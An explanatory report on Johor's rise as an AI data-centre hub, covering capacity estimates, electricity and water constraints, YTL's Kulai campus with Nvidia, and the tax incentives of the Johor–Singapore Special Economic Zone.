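# Johor's AI data-centre boom and the Johor–Singapore Special Economic Zone

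## How did Johor become a data-centre hub, and what has been built there?

Johor is the southernmost state of Peninsular Malaysia, across a narrow strait from Singapore. In 2021 its data centres had a capacity of about 10 megawatts (MW). By August 2026 the property consultancy Knight Frank counted 1,110 MW in operation and ranked Johor third in Asia-Pacific, after Tokyo and Singapore (Mustaffa, 2026, *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries*). The main sites are at Sedenak, Kulai and Iskandar Puteri. In January 2025 Malaysia and Singapore agreed to create the Johor–Singapore Special Economic Zone (JS-SEZ). American and Chinese companies have both invested in the state's data centres, and Johor has become part of a dispute over Chinese access to restricted American AI chips. The dispute led to new US rules in November 2026.

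### What a data centre is

A data centre is a building that houses large numbers of computers and keeps them powered, cooled and connected. In an AI data centre, most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most used to train and run AI models. A model learns patterns from a very large amount of data during training, then answers users' prompts in a stage called inference.

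Training and inference have different location requirements. Chandler (2025) explains in *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* that services such as gaming, share trading and video suffer from every millisecond of delay, so their computers need to be near users. A training run can take days or weeks with no user waiting for a reply, so a company can put it wherever land and power are cheap. Johor is close enough to Singapore to host delay-sensitive services, but it competes with sites all over the world for training.

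Besides land, a data centre needs a large, unbroken supply of electricity. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which many centres remove by evaporating water. Fibre-optic cables connect the site to its users, running under the sea if the users are abroad.

Data centres are usually measured by IT load, the electric power in megawatts that their computers draw, excluding cooling. Chandler puts a medium-sized centre at 40 to 50 MW and a large AI centre at up to 500 MW. Comparisons with households are less reliable. Chandler equates the medium-sized centre with about 125,000 homes, while AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reports that Malaysia's central bank equates a 50 MW centre with 22,000.

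The owner of a data centre is often not its user. Hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba that run cloud computing at very large scale, may build their own data centres. They may also rent space, power and cooling from another owner and install their own computers, which is called colocation. Several of Johor's largest campuses belong to landlords who rent to hyperscalers and do not always name their tenants.

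### Singapore's moratorium

Singapore is Southeast Asia's digital hub, but it has little land and imports both water and power. Chandler reports that by 2019 its data centres were using 7% of its electricity, and the government stopped approving new ones, a moratorium that lasted until January 2022. Developers who wanted to serve Singapore turned to Johor, across the strait. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne describes Johor as the "overwhelming" beneficiary of the moratorium and puts the benefit at US$35 billion.

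Most likely, Singapore's moratorium brought the first developers to Johor and the AI boom then made it a large hub. Two years into the moratorium, Johor still had about 10 MW of capacity, and almost all of the state's capacity opened after Singapore had started approving projects again. Construction time explains some of the delay, since a data centre takes a year or two to build. But demand for AI computing also rose everywhere after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Chandler cites Knight Frank's estimate that Malaysia drew more than $10 billion of data-centre investment in 2023 and three times as much in 2024.

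Singapore's reopening mostly did not draw the big projects back. One possible reason is that since 2022 Singapore has approved new data centres only if they meet sustainability requirements. AMRO, a regional body that monitors East Asian economies, judges in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) that these terms may be commercially viable for some retail operators, which let small amounts of space to many customers, but suit hyperscalers less well. AMRO gives no cost figures for this, but its judgement is consistent with Singapore's other constraints. A hyperscaler may want hundreds of megawatts in one place, and Singapore is still short of land and power, as it was in 2019.

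### Johor's advantages

Johor's most obvious attraction is cheap electricity. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) gives 2025 industrial rates of 6 to 9 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Malaysia and 21 to 24 cents in Singapore. At those rates, a steady 100 MW load would cost roughly $53–79 million a year in Malaysia and $184–210 million in Singapore.

The gap has probably narrowed since. Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the utility that runs the peninsula's grid, introduced a separate tariff for data centres in mid-2025. Yeoh Seok Hong, managing director of the utility group YTL Power, told The Star in August 2026 that data centres pay about 60 sen (15 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, while other industries pay 40. He was rebutting claims that data centres get subsidised power, so he had a reason to stress the higher price. AMRO expected the new tariff to raise data centres'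 bills by only 10 to 14%. Even at 60 sen, the same 100 MW would cost about $129 million a year, still well below Singapore's range.

Land is cheap too, and is available in very large blocks on former oil-palm estates. Construction is more expensive in Malaysia than in the Philippines, at $8–10 million per megawatt against $6–7 million, according to Stan. Speed may matter more than cost. In 2023 TNB started the Green Lane Pathway, a programme that aims to connect a data centre to the grid within 12 months. The wait had been more than three years, according to Chandler.

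Johor also benefits from being next to Singapore, which has a dense network of undersea cables and landing sites. AMRO notes that a data centre in Johor can connect to them at little cost and with little delay. Singapore's engineers are near enough to come over for urgent repairs.

Finally, Malaysia has stayed open to both sides of the US-China rivalry. AsiaOne lists Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba among Johor's investors. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud division unveiled two data centres there in June 2026, part of its largest infrastructure presence in Southeast Asia. Microsoft set out plans in November 2025 for a cloud region in Johor Bahru, the state capital. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that it had still given no opening date by August 2026.

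### Sedenak and Iskandar Puteri

Sedenak Tech Park lies about 40 miles inland from the border crossing, on a former oil-palm plantation. The property arm of JCorp, a conglomerate that the state owns, runs the park. Its first phase covers 700 acres and a second will add 640. Chandler described three campuses there in April 2025:

- Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore company, opened the first phase of a 150 MW campus in 2024, at a planned cost of $1.5 billion. It plans another 200 MW at a business park a few miles away.
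- Yondr Group of Amsterdam was building a hyperscale campus of 300 MW. In September 2025 the American operator Vantage Data Centers (2025) announced that it would buy this campus, alongside a $1.6 billion investment in its Asia-Pacific business led by affiliates of Singapore's GIC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority.
- Mitsui & Co. of Japan was developing a campus with its own solar farm.

Construction at Sedenak was still under way in May 2026, when Reuters photographed a site there. YTL Power has since also bought land in the park, according to BusinessToday's *Growing Optimism On YTL Power Data Centre Capability* (2026).

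In Iskandar Puteri, a city on the coast facing Singapore, data centres stand much closer to homes. TM Nxera, a joint venture between Telekom Malaysia and a unit of Singapore's Singtel, has a 64 MW hyperscale project beside the Eco Botanic housing estate. A homeowner told Mustaffa that land clearing began in 2025 and that new pylons went up in 2026. Residents of two other townships in the city objected to a different data centre earlier in 2026.

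Other operators in the state include China's ZDATA, Japan's NTT and Bridge Data Centres, which the American private-equity firm Bain Capital backs.

### YTL's campus at Kulai and the Nvidia partnership

More is publicly known about Kulai than about the other sites, because YTL Power is a listed company and stock analysts visit the campus. On 8 December 2023, the company announced that it would work with Nvidia, the American chip designer, to bring "the fastest supercomputers to Malaysia" by the middle of 2024. In *YTL to Advance AI Development in Malaysia in Collaboration with NVIDIA* (2023), YTL Power promised Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a Malay-language AI model, and a 500 MW data-centre park with 500 MW of on-site solar power. Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Partners with Malaysian Utility To Build AI Data Center* (2023) valued the project at RM20 billion ($4.3 billion at the time). YTL Power's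 shares rose to a record high.

The plan changed in March 2024, when YTL Power (2024) announced a supercomputer for the same 1,640-acre site, using Grace Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The AI facility did not open in mid-2024. By December 2024 the AI part of the campus was planned at 100 MW, and The Star's *YTL Power’s fate hinges on data centre growth* (2024) warned that tight GPU supply and regulatory developments could make it hard to finish on time.

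In October 2025, YTL opened a 20 MW building fitted with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, each of which joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in a single rack. An American customer, which YTL did not name, had contracted for part of it, according to The Star's *YTL Power’s DC business to boost earnings growth* (2025). YTL uses the rest for its own AI services. These include the YTL AI Cloud, which rents out computing, and Ilmu, the Malaysian language model that YTL promised in 2023, as Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia completes first Nvidia-powered data centre in Johor* (2025) reported. The facility opened more than a year late and at a fifth of the size planned in 2024, but its chips were a generation newer than those first announced.

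The Nvidia partnership made the campus famous but accounts for very little of the capacity taken up there. In *YTL Data Centre*, a Kenanga Investment Bank report on a June 2026 site visit, Teh (2026) found that tenants and YTL's own AI business had taken up 298 MW, of which only 7.5 MW was "Nvidia-partnered" AI infrastructure and the rest was colocation. The 7.5 MW is hard to reconcile with a 20 MW building, unless it excludes the part let to the American customer; Teh gives no breakdown. The other 290 MW may also be used for AI, since colocation tenants bring their own computers and may well fill the halls with GPUs. *YTL Power stamping its mark on DC sector*, a June 2026 article in The Star, reports four or five clients, most of them global hyperscalers.

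Operating capacity rose from 18 MW in early 2025 to 150 MW a year later, according to Teh (2026) in *3QFY26 In Line*, and had reached 188 MW across four data centres by the June visit. Two months later, Yeoh told Khoo that about 500 MW "has been built" and that tenants had taken about 300 MW. The 300 MW figure matches Teh's. The 500 MW figure probably includes unfinished buildings, because in June YTL's management expected 110 MW more by mid-2027 and a further 300 MW by the end of that year. For capacity running in mid-2026, 188 MW is the safer figure.

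The power supply has also departed from the 2023 plan. YTL has signed a supply agreement with TNB for 300 MW and is waiting for a second of the same size. On-site solar was to reach 215 MW by the end of 2026, the first part of a planned 500 MW. Teh notes that the solar plant has no batteries, so it can't supply power at night and the computers will depend on the grid for much of each day.

YTL has kept raising its targets. It originally planned 500 MW for the park, then 600 MW. In April, The Star's *YTL Power positioned for structural uplift ahead* (2026) reported a target of 1,000 MW by 2028, which rose to 1,200 MW in June. In August, Yeoh spoke of up to 2,000 MW across the whole group within five years. To move faster, YTL has begun building before it has tenants, so Teh left the next 300 MW out of Kenanga's valuation. In November 2026, the company denied that its Johor sites had helped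 to transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, calling the claim "completely untrue" in The Star's *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026).

### How much capacity does Johor have?

Published figures for Johor's data-centre capacity from 2024 onwards range from about 400 MW to more than 8,500 MW. They vary mostly because they refer to different dates and because some include planned data centres as well as running ones.

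| Figure | Date | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2021 | Knight Frank, in Mustaffa | Total capacity |
| 397 MW | 2024 | Knight Frank, in AMRO | Existing supply, at 12 data centres |
| Over 1,500 MW | 2024 | DC Byte, in Chandler | "Capacity", almost certainly including unfinished projects |
| 3,800 MW | September 2025 | Wood Mackenzie | Must be mostly capacity not yet running |
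| About 4,000 MW | November 2025 | Arizton, in Stan | Upcoming only: 700 MW under construction, 3,300 MW planned or announced |
| 7,000 MW | July 2026 | JLL, in AsiaOne | Total once everything planned is running |
| 1,110 MW | August 2026 | Knight Frank, in Mustaffa | Live IT load |
| 8,542 MW | August 2026 | Knight Frank, in TechRepublic | Pipeline of future projects |

Johor has 1,110 MW of data-centre capacity today, just behind Singapore's 1,118 MW and further behind Tokyo's 1,473 MW.

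The two large figures from 2026 measure different things. JLL, a property consultancy, describes its 7,000 MW as eight times the current level, which implies that about 875 MW was running and about 6,100 MW was still to come. Knight Frank's 8,542 MW covers only the pipeline, and adding live capacity gives a total of about 9,650 MW. The two firms' pipeline estimates therefore differ by about 2,400 MW, probably because they use different criteria to separate serious projects from early announcements. For the same reason, the rise from Arizton's 4,000 MW to Knight Frank's 8,542 MW does not show that the pipeline doubled in nine months.

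Natazha Harris, the chief executive of the state agency Invest Johor, told Mustaffa that 65 projects were "in various stages of approval" in late 2026. The tracking website Baxtel listed 31 facilities in operation. These counts also can't be compared directly, because a single project can contain several buildings, as Kulai does.

Very little of Johor's finished data-centre space is vacant. TechRepublic reports that Knight Frank puts Johor's colocation vacancy rate at 0.7%, compared with 4.9% in Singapore, 20.5% in Jakarta and 23.3% in Bangkok. Even if all 1,110 MW were colocation space, less than 8 MW would be free. The low vacancy rate is good evidence of demand for what Johor has already built, but weaker evidence about the pipeline, which is nearly eight times as large and depends on the grid and water supply as well as on tenants.

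## Can Johor supply the electricity and water?

Johor can probably supply the data centres it already has, but not yet everything developers have proposed. It is short of substations and power lines more than power stations. The water supply is less strained so far, partly because the state has approved less than a third of the treated water operators requested.

### Generating power and delivering it

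Peninsular Malaysia has a single grid, so a data centre in Johor can draw on power stations in other states. Malaysia says it has plenty of generating capacity. AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) gives a projected reserve margin of 28 to 36% for 2024–2030. The reserve margin is the spare capacity at peak demand, as a share of that demand. The International Energy Agency recommends 20 to 35%.

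That projection dates from 2024, and the margin may already be thinner. In November 2026 the energy ministry forecast demand of 22.5 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). AMRO puts the peninsula's capacity at 27 GW. If the ministry's figure covers only the peninsula and capacity has not grown, the margin would be about 20%.

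AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reports that no new gas-fired power will come online before the end of 2027. Data centres used a record 9.3% of Malaysia's electricity in the second week of August 2026, compared with an average of 7% for the year, because hot weather made their cooling systems work harder. The same weather left hydroelectric dams very low. At the end of November, however, Zulkifli's *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* (2026) reported an official assurance that supply would be sufficient for the next two years.

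Getting the power to a particular site is harder. A large campus needs a high-voltage substation and lines with spare capacity, and developers want to build dozens of campuses in the same few districts. Alvin Tan, an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, argues that the grid is under most strain where data-centre investment is concentrated, as Noor Baharin (2026) reported in *Johor's data centres could consume 40% electricity demand by 2035, says WoodMac*. The research firm BMI also thinks that grid connections could be a bigger bottleneck than generation, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). TNB plans to spend RM43 billion on grid upgrades, but major projects take five to ten years, far longer than it takes to build a data centre.

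TNB's Green Lane Pathway shortens the wait for a connection, but it can't add capacity to a full line, and Tan warns that the pathway could let data centres grow faster than the grid. Some electricity and water approvals take up to 18 months, according to industry feedback in MetProperty's *Johor Data Centre Boom Faces Power Grid Bottlenecks Despite Strong Investment* (2026). An analyst at DC Byte wrote that in 2025 Sedenak's park managers told prospective second-phase tenants they would have to wait until late 2026 for power and water.

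### How much power will data centres need?

Wood Mackenzie forecast in June 2026 that data centres could account for 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035. The starting share is unclear because Noor Baharin calls the 40% "an increase of around 24%", which could mean a rise from 24% or a rise of 24 percentage points from 16%.

BMI's forecast is much higher. BMI expects Johor's new data centres to need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, or 18% of the peninsula's supply, up from 6% in 2026. Thirty terawatt-hours a year is an average load of about 3.4 GW. Wood Mackenzie's figures imply that the whole state now uses roughly 2.6 GW, about 2 GW of it outside data centres. Even if that 2 GW grew by half, data centres with a 40% share of the state's total would use only about 2 GW. Wood Mackenzie therefore seems to assume that much less of the pipeline will be running in 2035 than BMI expects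 in 2031.

The national forecasts also differ. An Energy Commission official said in September 2026 that data centres could take up to 31% of the peninsula's electricity demand by 2035. Two months later, the energy ministry forecast that they would take 11% of Malaysia's demand in 2027 and 21% in 2050. The Commission's figure is an upper bound and leaves out Sabah and Sarawak, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

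### Why requests overstate use

The requests are far larger than any of these forecasts. By December 2024, data centres had applied for more than 11,000 MW, about 40% of the peninsula's capacity. By August 2026, projects across the country had approval for 12,300 MW, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). In November the trade minister, Johari Ghani, put the combined maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects at about 23,500 MW, as Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. That would be 87% of the peninsula's capacity, but many of the projects are unfinished.

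Maximum demand is what a campus would draw with every hall built, full and busy, which takes years if it happens at all. YTL Power, for example, had a 300 MW supply agreement for Kulai in June 2026 but only 188 MW in operation. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators also sign for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, since the expected profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it. The former manager thought that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built because of the new US chip rules.

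The government also expects data centres to use less power than they have requested. The energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, told parliament that their maximum demand would reach 8,390 MW by 2030, about two-thirds of what had been approved by August. Even this looks high beside the ministry's forecast of about 2,500 MW for 2027 (11% of 22.5 GW), because demand would have to more than triple in three years.

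Unused reservations still create a financial risk. Power stations and lines last for decades, and Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* reports that shorter commitments from some operators could make it harder to recover the cost of building them. If TNB builds for 12,300 MW and the data centres use half of that, someone else has to pay for the unused capacity.

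### New rules on power

Malaysia has responded by charging data centres more and by being more selective about which ones it accepts. The July 2025 tariff was expected to raise their bills by 10 to 14%, too little to deter many developers. The Corporate Renewable Energy Supply Scheme, which began in September 2024, lets a company buy renewable electricity directly from an independent producer. This can pay for new solar farms, but the electricity usually still travels over the public grid, so the scheme does little to relieve substations that are near capacity.

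New projects in Johor must now show where their electricity will come from, and AsiaOne reports that renewable energy is increasingly a condition of approval. BMI describes a stricter rule, under which operators must show they have access to their own power and water before they connect to the grid. The requirement probably varies by project, because a state committee judges each application separately.

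On 24 February 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia had for nearly two years restricted new data centres unrelated to AI, to protect the grid and the water supply. The source for this, *Malaysia is saying No the wrong types of Data Center* in the commentary newsletter jssezmonitor, cites no regulation and does not explain how officials decide what counts as AI. Such a rule would limit who gets power but would not necessarily reduce total use, since AI data centres are among the largest users.

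The government plans to open a separate wholesale electricity market for data centres and other very large users by 2029 or 2030, as Zulkifli (2026) reported in *Malaysia bakal rangka pasaran elektrik khas pusat data menjelang 2029*. The market is meant to protect supply for households and factories. Many projects now under construction will be running before it opens.

### Gas, solar and nuclear power

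Most of the new round-the-clock supply will come from gas. AMRO expects Malaysia to add 6 to 8 GW of gas-fired capacity by 2030, and the economy minister said in September 2026 that the country would need 9 GW more by 2032. Part of this will replace coal, which Malaysia plans to phase out by 2044, rather than add to supply. Johor has about 6.8 GW of generating capacity, mainly gas and coal, and 2.1 GW of coal plants will close in the 2030s. BMI expects Malaysia's thermal capacity to grow by a net 3 GW between 2028 and 2031. It calculates that Johor's data centres would use more than 90% of the growth in the peninsula's electricity output between 2026 and 2031.

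Malaysia also plans up to 10 GW of new renewable capacity by 2030. The largest project near the data centres is the Southern Johor Renewable Energy Corridor, which is to have up to 4 GW of peak solar capacity and 5.12 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Fully charged, those batteries could run Johor's current 1,110 MW of computers for less than five hours, so the data centres would still need gas or coal for much of the night. The government is also considering nuclear power, which would not start before 2040.

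### How data centres use water

Most of the water goes to cooling. In evaporative cooling, water carries heat from the computer halls to a tower, where some of it evaporates, removing the heat. The operator must continuously replace the water that evaporates. A closed-circuit system circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes and releases the heat into the outside air. It needs very little new water but usually more electricity, especially in a hot climate, so saving water this way usually adds to the load on the state's grid.

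*Stressing over Johor's 'water stress'* (w.media, 2025) cites a late-2025 estimate by James Rix of JLL that about 60% of Malaysia's data centres used evaporative cooling. An operator can keep an evaporative system and feed it treated wastewater instead of drinking water. The same amount of water evaporates, but it doesn't come from the supply that households use.

The standard measure is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of electricity that the computers consume. Johor requires a WUE below 1.8, according to BTW Media. At that limit, a 100 MW data centre running at full load would use:

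100,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.8 litres = 4.32 million litres a day

AMRO estimates that data centres use 4.2 million litres of water a day per 100 MW, which works out to a WUE of 1.75 litres per kilowatt-hour. A typical water-cooled data centre would therefore already meet the limit, so the limit is not very demanding.

The table repeats the calculation for the whole state and compares the result with Johor's average output of treated water, 2,034 million litres a day.

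| IT load | Water at a WUE of 1.8 (million litres a day) | Share of treated-water output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 4.3 | 0.2% |
| 1,110 MW, running in August 2026 | 48 | 2.4% |
| 7,000 MW, if everything in JLL's count is built | 302 | 15% |

These are upper limits for data centres that obey the rule, since few run at full load all day and some use hardly any water. w.media cites a much larger estimate, that cooling 5 GW in Johor might take 675 million cubic metres of water, but gives no period. The same article also gives a rate of 4.16 million litres a day per 100 MW, at which 5 GW would use about 76 million cubic metres a year, roughly a ninth as much.

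### How much water does Johor have?

Johor's 48 treatment plants are designed to produce 2,352 million litres a day, which leaves about 318 million to spare on an average day. If all 7,000 MW of data centres were built and used water at the water usage effectiveness (WUE) limit, they would take nearly all of that. Other users' needs are also growing. The state expects total demand to reach 2,700 million litres a day in 2030 and 3,000 million in 2035.

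Two new water plants, at Semangar and Layang, will add 210 million litres a day. Semangar will supply 50 million of that from 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Loji Air Semangar Johor tambah 50j liter air sehari* (2026). Together they would raise Johor's capacity to about 2,560 million litres a day, still short of the demand forecast for 2030. Two more plants, with a combined capacity of 290 million litres a day, were still being designed in May 2026, according to w.media's *How Johor deals with thirsty data centers* (2026). Johor will also need at least one of these by 2030 unless demand grows much more slowly than forecast.

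Data centres are currently allocated a small share of Johor's treated water. State executive councillor Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh told the assembly on 20 November 2026 that the 19 operating centres had asked for 73.1 million litres a day and that the state had approved 21.3 million, or 1.05% of output. Households use 904 million and industry 635 million. The chief minister's statement in Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026) makes clear that the 21.3 million is the approved amount, so actual use could be lower. EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) treats it as the amount used.

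At a WUE of 1.8, 21.3 million litres a day would cool only about 490 MW at full load, less than half of the capacity now running. Reclaimed water fills part of the gap. By late 2025 the national sewerage company and Johor Special Water were supplying data centres with 12 million litres a day of treated effluent from 13 sewage works. Bridge Data Centres has built its own reclamation plant, which processes 5 million litres a day and could expand to 20 million. ZDATA says its centre runs entirely on treated wastewater, and NTT plans closed-circuit cooling. Parliament heard in 2025 that some data centres in Johor were buying water by the tanker.

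### Johor's water rules

The state began vetting projects on 29 April 2024, when it formed a committee of 20 agencies. Developers must satisfy the committee on water and electricity demand, local utility capacity and efficiency before they can seek planning permission. The committee rejected about 30% of the applications submitted between June and October 2024. AMRO attributes the rejections largely to operators that failed to show they would use resources sustainably. MetProperty cites practical problems, such as mismatched utility timetables and uncertainty over who would build the substations. Both explanations may be right, since the committee checks for each kind of problem.

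In August 2025 Johor raised water prices for industrial and other high-volume users. That November it told data centres with water-intensive cooling that they would have to wait until 2027 for approval of their water supply. Around 26 November it also stopped approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centres, which it said could use up to 50 million litres a day.

The wording of the ban is puzzling because the data-centre industry uses tiers to rate reliability. A Tier I centre has a single path for power and cooling, Tier II adds some spare components, Tier III can stay on during maintenance, and Tier IV can survive a major equipment failure. A centre's tier doesn't determine how much water it uses, since centres at any tier can be built with or without evaporative cooling. w.media takes the ban to mean the industry's tiers, while AsiaOne describes only two categories of "extremely water-intensive"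 centres. Neither gives a definition from the state.

The figure of 50 million litres a day doesn't fit the industry's tiers either. Tier I and II centres are usually small, but at a WUE of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a single data centre would need about 1,160 MW of computers to use that much water, more than all of Johor had running in August 2026. The limits on water supply matter more than the ban. If the state did mean the reliability tiers, the ban probably stops few of the projects in the pipeline, because large commercial operators mostly build to Tier III or above.

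Johor has continued to tighten those limits. In November 2026 it told operators that need more water than their allocation to buy from Johor Special Water, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). It is also studying whether data centres could use treated water from polluted rivers, according to Mohd Ali's *Johor kaji pusat data guna air terawat daripada sungai tercemar* (2026). Federal ministers have urged states to be careful. In October, Johari warned that states sometimes approved projects without considering the available water, according to Alhadjri's *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres* (2026).

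The industry's objections have been fairly mild. Rix thinks Asia "got caught in the global backlash" against evaporative cooling after water shortages in parts of the United States, but he calls the method a 20th-century design that new centres should avoid. But converting an older centre is expensive. An analyst at the property firm Savills told AsiaOne that tighter scrutiny might send some investment to Thailand and other countries.

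### Have data centres caused water cuts?

There is no good evidence that data centres have caused water cuts. When taps ran dry in Pontian and Simpang Renggam in 2026, viral posts blamed data centres, but Fazli said that neither district had any and that a long drought had depleted the source. Cuts in late 2025 followed drought and pollution, including from a sand-mining accident that closed four treatment plants.

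In November 2026 Fazli also denied that data centres were draining six dams whose levels had fallen. He said all 19 centres get their treated water from the Semangar and Sungai Johor plants, which draw on the Johor River, not those dams. Fazli's government wants the investment, but his claim is specific enough to check, and it makes a direct link to the six dams unlikely.

Water could still run short on the Johor River, where the data centres share two plants with other customers. Fazli has warned that the main risk over the next 10 to 20 years is clusters of data centres running at the same time, because a drought or a treatment plant breakdown could then leave not enough water for everyone. The current drought may get worse before it eases. Fazli expected El Niño, the Pacific warming that tends to bring dry weather to the region, to peak in March 2027.

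## What does the special economic zone offer, and does Johor gain from data centres?

The Johor–Singapore Special Economic Zone offers low taxes and easier border crossing, but its largest tax breaks are for factories, logistics and regional offices. Data centres get their tax breaks from national schemes that apply anywhere in Malaysia. The country gains from data centres mostly by building them and selling them electricity. They create few permanent jobs, and they cause problems for people living beside them that the investment totals don't reflect.

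### The January 2025 agreement

Singapore and Malaysia signed the agreement on 6 January 2025 and exchanged it at a leaders' meeting the next day. They hoped to ratify it by the third quarter of that year. The terms appear in *Agreement between Singapore and Malaysia on the Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025), a factsheet from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry.

Despite its name, the zone lies entirely in Johor. It covers the Iskandar development region, around Johor Bahru, and Pengerang, a petrochemical centre further east. *Rafizi* (2025), from the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), gives the zone's area as 3,505 square kilometres, nearly five times the size of Singapore. The main data-centre sites at Sedenak, Kulai and Iskandar Puteri are all within the zone's nine "flagship" areas.

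The governments agreed to promote 11 sectors: manufacturing, energy, logistics, tourism, finance, business services, health, education, food security, the digital economy and the green economy. They aim to support 50 projects within five years and 100 within ten, and to create 20,000 skilled jobs. Rafizi Ramli, then Malaysia's economy minister, said the deadline for the jobs was ten years. Data centres presumably belong to the digital economy, but the governments' joint statement does not mention them.

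Much of the agreement concerns the border. Since March 2024 travellers have been able to clear Singapore's land checkpoints with a QR code instead of a passport. The governments promised to phase in more clearance capacity, automated immigration lanes and paperless clearance for goods. Singapore also now requires traders to have one permit instead of two for some goods passing through the country by land.

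Malaysia promised only to improve its existing passes, such as the DE Rantau Nomad Pass for remote foreign workers, and the agreement did not create a work permit for the zone. Work permits were still under discussion almost two years later. AsiaOne's *Singapore, Malaysia to strengthen cross-border connectivity, energy co-operation at Leaders' Retreat* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 the two prime ministers promised closer cooperation on the movement of "eligible foreign professionals".

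### The zone's tax breaks

Malaysia announced the zone's tax package on 8 January 2025. MIDA's *Guidelines for Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone (JS-SEZ) Tax Incentive Package* (2025) cover seven of the nine flagship areas, and applications are open until the end of 2034. The other two areas, Pengerang and Forest City, have their own packages. For comparison with the main incentives, the standard corporate tax rate is 24%.

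| Project | Area | Incentive | Minimum spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional headquarters ("global services hub") | Johor Bahru Waterfront, Iskandar Puteri | 5% tax for 15 years | RM50 million a year in operating costs |
| Smart logistics complex | Tanjung Pelepas | Tax allowance of 100% of capital spending over 5 years | RM500 million, excluding land |
| Specialty chemicals | Tanjung Langsat–Kong Kong | 5% or 10% tax for up to 10 years, or a tax allowance | RM500 million, excluding land |
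| Manufacturing for AI and quantum supply chains, medical devices, pharmaceuticals | Kulai–Sedenak | 5% tax for 10 or 15 years for new companies | RM500 million for 10 years, over RM1 billion for 15 |
| Aerospace manufacturing and repair | Senai–Skudai | As for Kulai–Sedenak | As for Kulai–Sedenak |

The seventh area, Desaru–Penawar, has an incentive for tourism projects. PwC's *2025/2026 Malaysian Tax Booklet* also lists an incentive for individuals, an income tax rate of 15% for up to ten years for "knowledge workers" in the zone's qualifying sectors.

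MIDA's list does not include running a data centre. The nearest item is the AI and quantum supply chain in Kulai–Sedenak, where several of Johor's largest campuses are, but MIDA classes it as manufacturing. A factory making server racks in Sedenak could therefore probably pay 5% tax, but a data centre buying them probably could not. Free Malaysia Today's *M'sia unveils tax incentive package to boost investments in SEZ* (2025) is less precise, listing AI among several qualifying "manufacturing and services activities". MIDA's guidelines are the better guide because they are later and more specific.

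### The national schemes that data centres use

Data centres can apply to the Digital Ecosystem Acceleration scheme (DESAC) instead. AMRO reports that a new company providing digital infrastructure can choose between a special tax rate of 10 or 15% and an investment tax allowance, which lets it set 60 or 100% of its capital spending against its taxable income. An existing company can get an allowance of 30 or 60%. How much a company gets depends on conditions such as its capital spending, full-time local staff and use of green technology.

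The allowance is probably worth more to most data centres than the low rate, because they spend so much on buildings and equipment before they earn anything. A second scheme, Malaysia Digital, offers benefits case by case. These can include quotas and passes for foreign specialists, and exemption from import duties, which matters because data centres import most of their equipment.

A global minimum tax narrows the difference between the zone's rates and the national ones. Since 2025 Malaysia has been able to charge a top-up tax when a multinational with annual revenue of at least €750 million pays an effective rate below 15% in the country. A company with a taxable profit of RM100 million would owe RM5 million at the zone's 5% rate and RM15 million at DESAC's higher rate. If it belonged to such a multinational, the top-up would raise the RM5 million to roughly RM15 million. Even full access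 to the zone's 5% rate might therefore be worth little to a hyperscaler such as Microsoft or Amazon.

The timing also suggests that the zone didn't cause the boom. Johor already had 397 MW of data centres in 2024, before the governments signed the agreement. The zone may have helped since then in smaller ways, through a one-stop centre for investors and easier travel for Singapore's engineers.

One aim of the zone is to trade more renewable electricity between Malaysia and Singapore, which could leave Johor's data centres competing with Singapore buyers for the same solar power. The amounts traded were still small when the governments signed the agreement. Singapore's Sembcorp Power began importing 50 MW from TNB in December 2024 under a two-year contract.

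### Progress by December 2026

Authorities approved RM88.83 billion of projects in the zone between January 2025 and June 2026, and ministers said on 2 November that 45% of this had been implemented, as Ng (2026) reported in *Johor-S’pore SEZ records $28b of approved projects*. Singapore supplied 61.7% of the zone's investment, according to Berita Harian's *JS-SEZ* (2026). The RM88.83 billion covers every sector, so it does not measure data-centre investment alone.

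Approvals averaged RM14.8 billion a quarter over the 18 months, but the first quarter of 2026 brought only about RM5.5 billion, according to *Malaysia says JS-SEZ remains on track despite delay in master plan launch* (Tan, 2026). One quarter isn't enough to show a decline, since a single large project can change the figure by billions.

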